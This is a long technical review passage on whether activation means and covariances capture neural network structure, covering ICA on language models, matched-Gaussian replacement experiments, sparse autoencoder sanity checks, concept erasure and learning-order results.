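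## Evidence from language model activations

Higher-order statistics are worth using only if real activations contain useful structure that the mean and covariance miss. Researchers have tested this by searching activations for non-Gaussian directions, and by replacing real activations with matched Gaussian samples to see whether the network's behavior changes.

### Fitting ICA to language models

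In June 2026, Liu and Han published a large search for non-Gaussian directions in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they recorded the residual stream at one million randomly chosen tokens and ran FastICA on those activations. They also analysed each model's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the model uses any context.

Standard FastICA software often fails to converge when run on raw activations, probably because outlier dimensions and massive activations inflate the standard deviations that whitening divides by.

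Liu and Han's main remedy is row normalisation, which divides every activation vector by its own length before centring and whitening. The vector for a first token with a massive activation then has the same length as any other. Normalisation also makes kurtosis easier to interpret, because differences in vector length between tokens give the values along every direction heavy tails, whether or not the direction means anything. However, it discards any information in the lengths.

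FastICA has converged when its directions stop moving from one iteration to the next. The usual rule requires every direction to settle, so a few that keep moving can cause a whole layer to fail. Liu and Han also accepted a layer if 95 per cent of its directions had settled. The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed with a million activations each.

| Rule | Raw activations | Row-normalised activations |
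|---|---|---|
| Every direction settles | 2 | 8 |
| At least 95 per cent settle | 6 | 10 |

For the layers that still failed, they halved the number of directions and tried again.

However, convergence alone is weak evidence. With row normalisation, nine layers passed the strict rule when Liu and Han used only 1,000 activations, not many more than GPT-2's 768 dimensions. With so few activations, some directions single out individual tokens, and FastICA can converge to these as easily as to real features.

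A million activations is also far fewer than the d⁴ samples needed in the worst case, which is about 350 billion in 768 dimensions. That worst case applies to weakly non-Gaussian directions. By the rough d²/K² estimate from the previous section, a direction with an excess kurtosis of 20 could be found from about 1,500 samples, so the search is feasible if real directions are that extreme.

### How non-Gaussian the directions are

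Liu and Han measured excess kurtosis along three kinds of direction in the same normalised activations. Random directions had values close to zero, as the theory of random projections predicts. Directions from public SAEs had clearly higher values, although SAE training does not optimise for kurtosis. ICA directions had the highest values in all three models.

ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so even in pure noise it should find directions that look less Gaussian than random ones. In a million samples of 1,000-dimensional Gaussian noise, a direction that points straight at one sample has an excess kurtosis of about 1, so values near 1 are unremarkable. But Liu and Han list the excess kurtosis of 150 randomly sampled components (their term for the directions ICA returns), and half exceed 20, which is too large for chance to explain.

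### What the components respond to

Liu and Han tried to describe what each of these 150 components, 50 from each model, responds to. An annotator read the examples with the strongest scores, proposed a label, and wrote new prompts to test it. For instance, a GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 at a token in a sentence of advice to video-game players, the highest of any component at that token. On a sentence with the same structure about leaving a dinner, it scored 0.2 and ranked 634th.

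The annotators labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence. They could not interpret the remaining 8. A second expert then wrote new prompts to test the 127 high-confidence labels, and judged 121 of the labels supported and 6 partly supported.

These numbers probably make ICA look somewhat better than it is. The annotators were the project's own experts, they could see each component's kurtosis, and the second expert knew the label under test. The audit covered only ICA components, so it doesn't show how many random, PCA or SAE directions the same experts would have labeled confidently.

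The individual results still suggest that kurtosis and interpretability are correlated. Ten of the sampled components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, about what a search through noise could produce. Only one of these ten received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140.

One reason may be that high-kurtosis components tend to respond to very local context. Liu and Han measured how much context each component needs by feeding the model shorter and shorter pieces of text ending at the same token. They recorded the shortest piece, up to 11 tokens, for which the component stayed among the 15 strongest and kept its sign. Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models.

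A component for the word "after" in GPT-2's first layer had an excess kurtosis of 298 and needed only the word itself. A Gemma component for accusations of bad behaviour had an excess kurtosis of 4.3 and needed between four and five tokens on average. Exceptions include a Qwen component that seems to respond to a memorised string of code. It had an excess kurtosis of 184 but usually needed more than the 11 tokens tested.

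Of the 150 components, 98 responded mainly to a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter. An analyst who ranks directions by kurtosis will therefore see these narrow features first and may overlook broader ones, which are often less extreme. Deeper layers have more components that depend on context, but those that need the most context are often most common in the middle layers.

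### ICA, PCA and SAEs on the same tests

When ICA returns as many directions as there are dimensions, its scores are a rotation of the whitened PCA scores, so both sets of scores contain the same information. A linear classifier that could use every score would in principle do equally well with either. If ICA does better when the classifier can use only a few scores, the advantage must come from its choice of rotation, which covariance cannot determine.

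Liu and Han ran this comparison with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Its sparse-probing test selects the few features that best separate, say, world news from other news, and trains a classifier on those alone. They used eight data sets and two layers from each model. ICA consistently beat PCA and was competitive with public SAEs. It also beat smaller SAEs on the one Gemma layer where these were available, so SAE dictionary size doesn't explain ICA's performance.

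A second test removes the features most associated with one class and checks whether this degrades the classifier for that class more than the others. ICA did better than the SAEs when a small or moderate number of features were removed, but the SAEs matched or overtook it when more were removed. This result deserves little weight because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench and concluded that nobody should use this test at its standard settings to evaluate SAEs. The audit also found the benchmark's other measures noisier than expected, but ICA outperformed PCA in sparse probing in all three models.

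ICA and SAEs find partly the same directions. Among the 50 sampled GPT-2 components, the cosine similarity with the nearest SAE direction ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of 0.44. The nearest of about 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. Most components are therefore much closer to an SAE direction than expected by chance, but few are identical to one.

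Standard ICA returns at most d directions in d dimensions, which limits what these results can show about superposition. Even if GPT-2's residual stream represented tens of thousands of features, ICA would return at most 768 directions, some of which may mix several features. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a low-compute first look at a model, not as a replacement for SAEs. Their results show that the choice of rotation matters for interpretation but leave open how many features a layer holds.

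### Replacing activations with matched Gaussian samples

The network may not use the structure that an analyst finds in its activations. A more direct test is to feed it artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and see how it responds.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They collected real activations from random tokens and compared them with matched Gaussian samples and two other kinds of artificial activations:

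- Shuffled samples take each coordinate from a different real activation. This keeps the exact distribution of each coordinate but destroys the relationships between coordinates.
- Random samples point in arbitrary directions and have realistic lengths.

To study how the network treats the space around an activation x, they moved around a circle that passes through it. If u is a unit vector perpendicular to x, the points on the circle are

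x(θ) = ‖x‖ (cos θ · x/‖x‖ + sin θ · u)

All these points have the same length as x. Finlayson and colleagues passed each one through one or more layers and measured what they call norm growth, the length of the output divided by the length of the input. In most of these tests they removed the preceding text, leaving only the marker at the start, but keeping the text gave similar results.

Norm growth is modest in a broad region around real activations and much higher in the surrounding directions. The matched Gaussian samples fall in this region, but the random samples don't. By this coarse measure, matching the mean and covariance is enough to place an artificial activation in the same region as real ones. The shuffled samples also fall there, so even the covariances between coordinates are unnecessary for this.

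Real activations differ from the matched Gaussian samples in finer detail. At many layers, a real activation sits on a small local peak of norm growth inside the broad region. The Gaussian samples have no such peak, except for a very small one in Qwen. At many layers the samples shrink, while real activations generally grow. A layer can shrink a vector only by adding something that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions.

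These differences are large enough that a simple threshold on norm growth can separate real activations from matched Gaussian samples. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real activation scores higher than a randomly chosen artificial one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The last column is for a different test, described below.

| Model | Norm growth, worst layer | Norm growth, median layer | Norm growth, best layer | Barrier height |
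|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.555 | 0.897 | 0.983 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.618 | 0.928 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.478 | 0.830 | 0.965 | 0.938 |

The AUROC varies so much across layers that reporting only the best values would be misleading. In Qwen, it was 0.621 at layer 4, 0.923 at layer 11, 0.690 at layer 16 and 0.965 at layer 26. At the last layer, it was no better than chance.

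Matching the covariances still mattered more than matching each coordinate's distribution at most of the layers tested. The shuffled samples have the correct distribution for each coordinate, including outliers, while the matched Gaussian samples have the correct covariances. The shuffled samples were easier to tell from real activations at every layer tested in Llama and Qwen, and at most of those in OLMo.

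### Barriers between activations

In the barrier test, Finlayson and colleagues moved the input at a steady rate around a circle that passes through two activations and measured how fast the output moved. The layers pull nearby inputs together where the output moves slowly and push them apart where it moves quickly.

Each real activation lies in a slow region, and a fast stretch, which Finlayson and colleagues call a barrier, separates one real activation from another. Two matched Gaussian samples usually share a single slow region with no barrier between them. Barrier height therefore distinguishes real pairs from artificial ones, and the last column of the table gives the AUROCs. Speeds for a single layer did not differ significantly between real and artificial activations, so the effect builds up over several layers.

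This is roughly what we would expect if a layer holds many distinct sparse features. Two inputs with different active features would have very different meanings, and later layers would increase the difference. A Gaussian sample would contain a little of many features and wouldn't correspond to any particular input. But the experiment doesn't test this explanation, and any other non-Gaussian structure the network responds to, such as tight clusters of similar tokens, might also produce barriers.

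A few massive activations in the sample used to estimate the covariance could also explain the result. They would make the matched Gaussian samples too large in the affected coordinates at every token, and the network could then respond differently to these samples than to real activations without using any sparse features. Repeating the test with a covariance estimated only from tokens without massive activations would test this explanation.

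Finlayson and colleagues also tried to use the barriers to control a model. They subtracted the average Llama activation on English text from the average on Chinese text, and added the difference to activations on English text. This made the model's most likely next token Chinese in 59.2 per cent of cases. Tuning the size of the addition raised the figure to 68.1 per cent. Choosing the size separately for each activation, so that the activation landed in the slow region on the other side of the barrier, raised it to 69.1 per cent. On text from a different source than the tuning data, this last step raised the figure by more, from 74.8 to 77.9 per cent.

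The barriers are therefore useful for control, but a difference between two means did most of the work.

### Building activations from SAE latents

If the matched Gaussian behaves differently from real activations because it lacks sparse features, then artificial activations made of sparse features should behave more like real ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) had already tested this idea on an early layer of GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*.

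One experiment moved a real activation in small steps towards a target and recorded how much the activations after the final layer changed. The change usually stayed small for a while and then rose sharply. The steepest rise came after 41 steps on average when the target was another real activation, and after 52 or 53 when it was a matched Gaussian sample.

They then made targets from SAE latents. For the simplest kind, they assigned the latent strengths from a real activation to randomly chosen latents. For a more careful kind, they replaced each latent with one that is active about equally often. For the most careful kind, they also tried to reproduce the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

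The table compares each kind of target with real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Because the targets lie at different distances from the starting point, Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the test with each path divided into 100 equal steps.

| Target | Mean steps to steepest rise | Gap from real targets, fixed steps | Gap from real targets, equal division |
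|---|---|---|---|
| Latents matched for frequency and angle | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Randomly chosen latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Matched Gaussian sample | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

The matched Gaussian is the least realistic target in both versions. Giglemiani and colleagues emphasise that the relationships between latents matter, because matching frequency and angle brought the targets much closer to real ones. This holds for fixed steps, but with equal division the randomly chosen latents did slightly better than the matched ones. It is safer to conclude that, in this test, a combination of SAE latents resembles a real activation more than a Gaussian sample does, however the latents are chosen.

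A second test did not favour the SAE latents. Giglemiani and colleagues moved each kind of activation towards a matched Gaussian sample and counted the steps until the final-layer activations had changed by a fixed amount. Real activations took the most steps, so they were the least sensitive. The carefully matched latents were about as sensitive as Gaussian samples, and the latents matched only for frequency were more sensitive. Errors in the SAE's reconstructions explained little of the difference.

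So real activations have some property that makes them less sensitive to small disturbances, and neither a covariance matrix nor this way of combining SAE latents reproduces it. One possible explanation is that certain latents tend to be active together, a pattern the researchers did not try to match. The results come from one layer of one small model, and the later work on three larger models didn't include activations built from SAE latents.

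### Do SAEs beat PCA because features are sparse?

People who believe that networks represent sparse features often point out that SAE latents are easier to interpret than principal components. They argue that a network need not have directions that each respond to one recognisable thing, so if we find many more of them by looking for sparsity than by looking for variance, sparsity is probably a real property of the representation.

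The comparison with PCA may be unfair in two ways. First, an SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, each responsible for a tiny part of what the network does, while PCA has only as many components as there are dimensions. Someone with an hour to understand as much of a layer as possible might therefore still learn more from PCA. Second, people may find rarely active directions easier to put into words, in which case the comparison partly measures our own habits of description. ICA beats PCA without having any more directions, which helps answer the first objection but not the second.

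A more serious objection is that SAEs can also find interpretable latents in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions had the weights from the start of training. For others, they replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and either replaced or kept the token embeddings.

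To score interpretability, Heap and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it. Given passages with certain tokens highlighted, the model then used only the explanation to predict whether those tokens activated the latent. At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random models overlapped. The gap was wider in the smaller models, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of one-layer models in which the scores separated trained networks from random ones.

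A control experiment shows that the structure comes from consistent token vectors. It used the trained model but gave each token a fresh Gaussian vector every time it appeared, so the word "after", for example, no longer had a consistent representation. Interpretability scores fell to near chance. Learned weights were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for high scores, whereas every version with high scores had consistent token vectors.

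Even without training, the text itself can produce extreme kurtosis along a direction with an obvious interpretation. Suppose an untrained model gives every token a random unit vector in 768 dimensions, and one token makes up a thousandth of the text. Along that token's vector, the other tokens have roughly Gaussian values with variance 1/768, while the token itself has a value of 1. The excess kurtosis along this direction is about 190, comparable to the most extreme components that Liu and Han sampled.

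Random layers then preserve much of this structure. In a toy example, Heap and colleagues projected three heavy-tailed features into two dimensions and passed the result through a random two-layer network to show how sparse structure could survive. They leave open whether random networks only preserve such structure or also create some.

An SAE may not need to learn its directions to score highly for interpretability. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. For sparse probing, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On synthetic data, three of the four SAE designs tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

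### What training adds

Covariance misses structure whether that structure comes from the text or from training. A covariance matrix doesn't reveal the direction for "after" in either a random network or a trained one. But researchers usually want to know what a network has learned to compute, and the random-network results mean they can't treat a direction's kurtosis, or a good explanation of it, as evidence that training produced the direction.

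This weakens the ICA results, because Liu and Han did not fit ICA to random models, and the components with the highest kurtosis are mostly ones for single tokens, which a random network would probably have too. The components that depend on context are stronger evidence. One in Gemma responds when a text refers back to one of two recently mentioned alternatives, and needs between eight and nine tokens to do so. A random network seems unlikely to have such a component, but fitting ICA to one would test this directly.

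Heap and colleagues compared SAE latents from trained and random models by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, while in random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

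Reproducibility may be an even simpler check. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs with different seeds on a trained GPT-2 and on a random one. Both models produced latents with high interpretability scores, but the random model's latents did not recur across seeds.

The matched-Gaussian experiments are harder to explain by the text alone, because they measure how a trained network's layers respond to an activation, not just how activations are distributed. But Finlayson and colleagues tested only trained models, so the local peaks and barriers could still be a consequence of the architecture and the input, in which case they would also appear in models with random weights. If they appeared only after training, they would be the strongest evidence so far that networks learn to use structure beyond the mean and covariance.

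## Where mean and covariance are enough

The mean and covariance are enough to answer some questions exactly, however sparse or non-Gaussian the activations are. For other questions, they give an approximation whose accuracy depends on the data, the network and how long the network has trained.

### Changing the weights of a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If an engineer changes the weights by Δ, the output changes by Δx, and the average squared length of this change is

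E‖Δx‖² = tr(Δ E[xxᵀ] Δᵀ)

The uncentred second moment E[xxᵀ] therefore determines the error, much as the feature covariance determines the error of a linear readout. If the engineer can also adjust the layer's bias, the covariance is enough, because the best bias cancels the average change in the output.

GPTQ and SparseGPT are well-known methods for compressing language models one layer at a time while limiting this error. GPTQ rounds weights to a few bits each, and SparseGPT sets many of them to zero. Both use the second-moment matrix to adjust the remaining weights to offset part of the error.

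For example, the four activation vectors from the first section have a second-moment matrix with 6.5 and 3.5 on the diagonal and 3.5 off it. Suppose an output adds the two coordinates, h₁ + h₂, and the engineer wants to delete one of the two weights. Deleting the weight on h₁ gives an average squared error of 6.5, and deleting the weight on h₂ gives 3.5. With the weight on h₂ deleted, raising the weight on h₁ from 1 to 1.54 lowers the error from 3.5 to 1.6, because h₁ carries some information about h₂.

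The result is exact for one layer only. It treats all output coordinates as equally important, although later layers may depend on some much more than others. K-FAC accounts for this with a second matrix, built from the output gradients, but it only approximates the change in the loss.

### A small average error can hide a large one

Suppose one input direction contains only a rare feature, which has strength 10 on one input in 10,000, and another contains a Gaussian signal with variance 0.02 on every input. The layer copies both to its output. Deleting the weights for the rare feature gives an average squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for the Gaussian signal, so a method that minimises average error will delete the rare feature first.

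This choice leaves the output unchanged on 9,999 of 10,000 inputs and makes it wrong by 10 on the remaining one. Deleting the Gaussian signal would have caused a typical error of 0.14, and an error above 0.71 on fewer than one in a million inputs.

An engineer who knows which inputs contain the feature can protect it by computing the second moment on those inputs, where deleting the feature gives a squared error of 100. The same approach works for estimates of curvature.

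### Hiding a concept from linear classifiers

Covariance also determines whether a linear classifier can predict a concept from a network's activations. In 2023, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced LEACE, a method for removing a concept, such as grammatical gender, from activations. It relies on the cross-covariance between the activations and the concept's label, which is the average product of the two after subtracting their means. A linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess if and only if this cross-covariance is nonzero.

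When a label with two values has zero cross-covariance with the activations, both classes have the same mean activation, so a linear classifier's average score is the same for both. Common losses such as cross-entropy are convex in the score, so replacing every score with that average never raises the average loss. The classifier therefore does no better than a constant guess. If the class means differ, a linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess by putting a small weight on the direction in which they differ.

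To make the cross-covariance zero, LEACE subtracts part of each activation. If c is the cross-covariance with a two-valued label, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of x, the new activation is

x − c · (cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

Among linear methods that remove the cross-covariance, this one changes the activations least in average squared distance.

The guarantee covers the loss but not the accuracy. Suppose an activation in class A equals −1 on 90 per cent of inputs and 9 on the rest, and class B has the same values with the signs reversed. Both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 9. Logistic regression learns a weight of zero, because any other weight would raise its average loss. But a rule that assigns negative values to A and positive ones to B is right 90 per cent of the time. The rare large values cancel the common small ones in the mean, which hides a difference present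 on every input. A nonlinear classifier could learn this difference through ordinary training.

### The order in which image classifiers learn

Covariance can also explain much of what a network does early in training. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) trained a ResNet18 image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs and on three artificial copies of them. For the simplest copy, they drew each class's images from a Gaussian with that class's mean and covariance. The other two came from image generators that also capture higher-order structure, one more accurately than the other.

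The researchers started every network from the same weights and tested it on real photographs. For each network trained on a copy, the table shows how long it stayed as accurate as the network trained on the photographs.

| Training images | Steps with matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | About 50 |
| Simpler image generator | About 1,000 |
| More accurate image generator | About 2,000 |

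At first, the network used little beyond the mean and covariance of each class. This stage was short compared with the full training run of about 78,000 steps. The copy also contained much more information than a single covariance matrix, because it had ten means and ten covariances, and a mixture of ten different Gaussians is not Gaussian.

Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in four other architectures, including a vision transformer. A ResNet18 already trained on another set of images also learned in this order, although its weights were large and strongly correlated. The order therefore can't be due only to random starting weights, which make a weighted sum of many pixels nearly Gaussian.

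They explain the order with a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two classes. At first, its weights point along m, the difference between the class means. The weights then turn towards Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the covariance within the classes. This gives less weight to directions in which each class varies widely. The fourth cumulant within the classes affects the weights only after that. The neuron's decision boundary is a straight line at every stage, so it comes to use more complex statistics without learning a more complex kind of function.

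Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones. In one test, they edited images from one class to give them the mean and covariance of another. For a single pixel, this means subtracting the old mean, multiplying by the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one, and adding the new mean. Their method does this for all pixels jointly, changing the images as little as possible on average.

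After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, one kind of network, ConvNeXt, assigned more than 40 per cent of the edited images to the new class. Networks that ignored the edit would have assigned well under 10 per cent to it. This is direct evidence that changing second moments changes how a partly trained network classifies images, though even at the peak most images did not switch to the new class.

The effect faded with further training. Belrose and colleagues also tested the networks on random images that matched each class's mean and covariance but had as little other structure as possible. Accuracy on these images rose and then fell, often to below chance by the end of training. It hardly fell for simple data sets such as the MNIST handwritten digits, where random images with the right mean and covariance already look like digits.

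### The same order in language models

Belrose and colleagues showed that the frequencies of word pairs, or bigrams, in text are second moments. Each token can be represented by a vector with one coordinate per vocabulary item, set to 1 for the token that occurs and 0 for all the others. The average product of the "New" coordinate at one position and the "York" coordinate at the next is then the frequency of "New York" at those positions. Similarly, the frequencies of triples are third moments.

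One study tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at different stages of training, on generated text that followed only the single-token or bigram frequencies of their training data. The loss reached a first low point after roughly 64 to 256 training steps, then rose until about step 1,024, because the models first learned these simple frequencies and then moved away from them. The loss then fell below its first low point, probably because the models had learned to pick up the pattern from earlier in the same passage (in-context learning).

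Other studies extend this to higher orders. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) trained transformers on a collection of simple stories and tested them on artificial versions that kept only interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens. The transformers learned interactions among a few tokens first, then among progressively more. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' predictions with the frequencies of n-word sequences. The correlation peaked later in training for larger n, including in models that are not transformers, and larger models' predictions diverged further from the frequencies of short sequences.

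Bigram statistics are second moments, but they avoid the identification problem because each token has its own coordinate. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and the bigram matrix has a separate entry for each one, however rare. Once a model represents the tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the matrix of second moments between two neighbouring positions has only 16.8 million entries. Belrose and colleagues proved that texts with the same bigram frequencies have the same second moments in this smaller space. But different bigram frequencies can also give the same second moments there.

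Frequency may be a simpler explanation for the order of learning. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that networks may just learn the most frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics. If so, a network could learn a common three-word pattern before a rare two-word one. The experiments above don't separate the effect of a pattern's frequency from the effect of its statistical order.

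Rare items can also affect how a model learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes an experiment in which Chan and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences. In-context learning emerged only when items came in bursts and the data had a long tail of rare classes.

### How far covariance takes a trained classifier

For a classifier trained with squared error, the means and covariances of the outputs determine the average loss exactly. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, write it as

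loss = Σₜ p(t) ( tr Σₜ + ‖μₜ − t‖² )

Here t is the target output for a class, p(t) is the share of inputs in that class, and μₜ and Σₜ are the mean and covariance of the network's outputs for it. Any non-Gaussian structure in the outputs has no effect on this loss. But the means and covariances of the inputs may not be enough to calculate those of the outputs, because nonlinear layers can turn higher-order structure into differences in mean and covariance. (The next section covers the problem of predicting a whole network's average output.)

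Fischer and colleagues measured how much accuracy small, fully connected networks lose when they use only means and covariances. On MNIST, networks trained on real digits were at least 94 per cent accurate. Training on Gaussian samples with each digit's mean and covariance lowered accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. They then trained what they call a statistical model, which has the same weights as a network but passes only means and covariances from layer to layer. This lowered accuracy by another 0.9 points, so most of the loss came from simplifying the images rather than the calculations inside the network.

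On CIFAR-10, the statistical model reached 37.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 34.8 per cent for networks trained on the photographs. It possibly did better because it used means and covariances estimated from all 50,000 images, while the ordinary networks learned from 100 at a time. Both scores are far below those of convolutional networks. Covariance therefore describes these fully connected networks well partly because they fail to use the other structure in the images.

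Batterman and Woodward (2025) emphasise this other structure in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. They argue that image classifiers generalise so well because they find correlations among more than two pixels, which are abundant in natural images. The two positions are compatible if stronger networks use higher-order structure that weaker ones miss, as the later stages of training in the ResNet18 experiment also suggest.

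### Two classes with the same mean and covariance

Fischer and colleagues also built a task with two classes that covariance cannot distinguish. The inputs are points in a plane, drawn from a mixture of four Gaussians. Both classes have zero mean and the same covariance, but their third cumulants have opposite signs.

Ordinary networks classified about 96 per cent of the points correctly. A statistical model that used only the mean and covariance of each class did no better than chance. With the third cumulant added to its first layer, the model did nearly as well as the ordinary networks. Its later layers still passed on only means and covariances, so higher-order structure mattered only at the input.

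The earlier example, where class A has the values −1 and 9 and class B has 1 and −9, shows how layers can do this. Its two classes also have equal means and variances and opposite third cumulants. The networks in the experiment applied z + z²/2 at each layer, and the table shows how applying it twice affects the two classes.

| | Mean, A | Mean, B | Variance, A | Variance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
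| Input | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| After one layer | 4.5 | 4.5 | 225 | 81 |
| After two layers | 127 | 55 | – | – |

The first layer turns the difference in third cumulants into a difference in variance, and the second turns that into a difference in means, which a linear readout can use. The covariances of the classes differ clearly after the first layer, although they were the same at the input, so whether covariance is enough depends on which layer you measure.

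This experiment doesn't show how often real tasks depend on third or higher cumulants alone. In natural data, classes usually differ in their means and covariances too, and those differences helped the classifiers in the other experiments.

### Gaussian universality

Results known as Gaussian universality, or Gaussian equivalence, explain why second moments sometimes predict a network's performance so well. They show that, as the number of dimensions grows, certain methods have the same error on realistic data as on a suitably chosen Gaussian model of those data. Refinetti and colleagues list applications to random features, to kernel regression (which predicts from similarities between inputs), and to some two-layer networks and autoencoders trained on realistic synthetic data.

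When a neuron's total input is nearly Gaussian, its mean and variance determine the average of any nonlinear function the neuron applies. The input becomes nearly Gaussian through the central limit theorem, which also makes most projections of a superposed layer look Gaussian.

Fischer and colleagues give conditions under which the Gaussian approximation works from layer to layer, even in a trained network. In a layer with N neurons, the weights must have a typical size of about 1/√N, and correlations between pairs of neurons must be about 1/N or smaller. Neurons in the next layer must also respond to nearly uncorrelated parts of the activity. The cumulants above second order then shrink at least as fast as 1/√N. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the approximation also worked fairly well in networks with only ten neurons per layer.

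As with projections, the approximation is less accurate when few sparse inputs are active at once. If a neuron gives equal weight to 4,096 independent inputs, each active with probability p and equally likely to be +1 or −1 when active, the excess kurtosis of their sum is 0.02 at p = 0.01 and 2.4 at p = 0.0001.

Learning can also make the Gaussian approximation fail. If a neuron learns to rely mainly on one sparse feature, its input is about as non-Gaussian as that feature, however wide the layer is. The single neuron that Refinetti and colleagues studied matched the Gaussian theory at the start of training and departed from it once higher-order cumulants helped with the task. This fits the earlier result that a trained network could find a direction hidden in the fourth cumulant when random features could not.

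Universality is therefore most useful for random networks, early training and tasks where higher-order structure doesn't help. We can infer little from it about whether a trained layer contains sparse features, because two layers can have the same average error while representing very different things.

### Correlated features can help one another

Prieto and colleagues show that when features are correlated, overlap between their directions can help a network, and the features' covariance then shapes how the network arranges them. The standard account of superposition instead treats overlap as a source of interference that the network has to remove.

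Suppose two features always have the same value, and a network must store both in one dimension. It multiplies each feature by 1/√2, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by 1/√2 to read either feature back. The reading for the first feature is ½x₁ + ½x₂, which equals x₁ because x₁ = x₂, so interference from the second feature supplies half of the correct value.

The best linear autoencoder with m dimensions projects the features onto their first m principal components. If the feature covariance has rank m or less, the autoencoder rebuilds every feature perfectly, even if there are far more than m of them. The squared weights of this solution sum to m. If the autoencoder instead gives each of n features its own direction of length 1 and filters out the interference, the sum is about n, so weight decay favours the solution based on covariance.

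Prieto and colleagues tested this on text from Wikipedia. Each sample recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, and an autoencoder with a ReLU compressed these records into fewer dimensions. The network arranged the months in a circle. PCA on the original data gives the same circle, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts. A linear decoder recovered 98 per cent of the variance in the months from the compressed records, although no two months' directions were at right angles.

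The network handled rarer words differently. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real text, overlap with related words, such as the band members' surnames, helped, and the reconstruction was better than for the word alone in 81 per cent of the samples that contained "Beatles". The same overlap could have caused false alarms when the related words appeared without "Beatles", but the ReLU prevented these.

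In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half of the variance of each of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached this level only with a nonlinear decoder. By this measure, linear decoding was enough for the most frequent words but missed most of the words that the network stored reasonably well.

The balance also depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, the ReLU autoencoder matched the PCA solution when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it instead arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as seen in toy models with uncorrelated features.

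Features can form a circle in a network's activations without being correlated. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so the numbers were uncorrelated, but the network still arranged them in circles. It represented each number by sines and cosines, which it used in the calculation. The network got 94 per cent of answers right when only these coordinates were kept, and 3 per cent when they were removed.

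These experiments don't remove the identification problem. The researchers knew the features in advance and could calculate their covariance directly, whereas an analyst of a language model sees only the covariance of the activations. A network may also arrange features meaningfully without representing each one accurately. In the text experiment, words with less than 30 per cent of their variance explained still formed sensible clusters, probably because the network placed them according to the words they usually occur with.

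## Predicting a network's average output from its moments

If the mean and covariance describe typical behaviour well enough, we should be able to predict a network's average output from them without running it on any input. The usual way to estimate that average is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. The mean squared error is the output's variance divided by the number of runs, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs.

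### Covariance propagation

Covariance propagation carries a mean and a covariance matrix through the network one layer at a time. Fischer and colleagues used this method in the statistical model they trained on handwritten digits.

A linear layer's output mean and covariance follow exactly from those of its input. If the input h has mean m and covariance C, the output z = Wh has mean Wm and covariance WCWᵀ, whatever the distribution of h.

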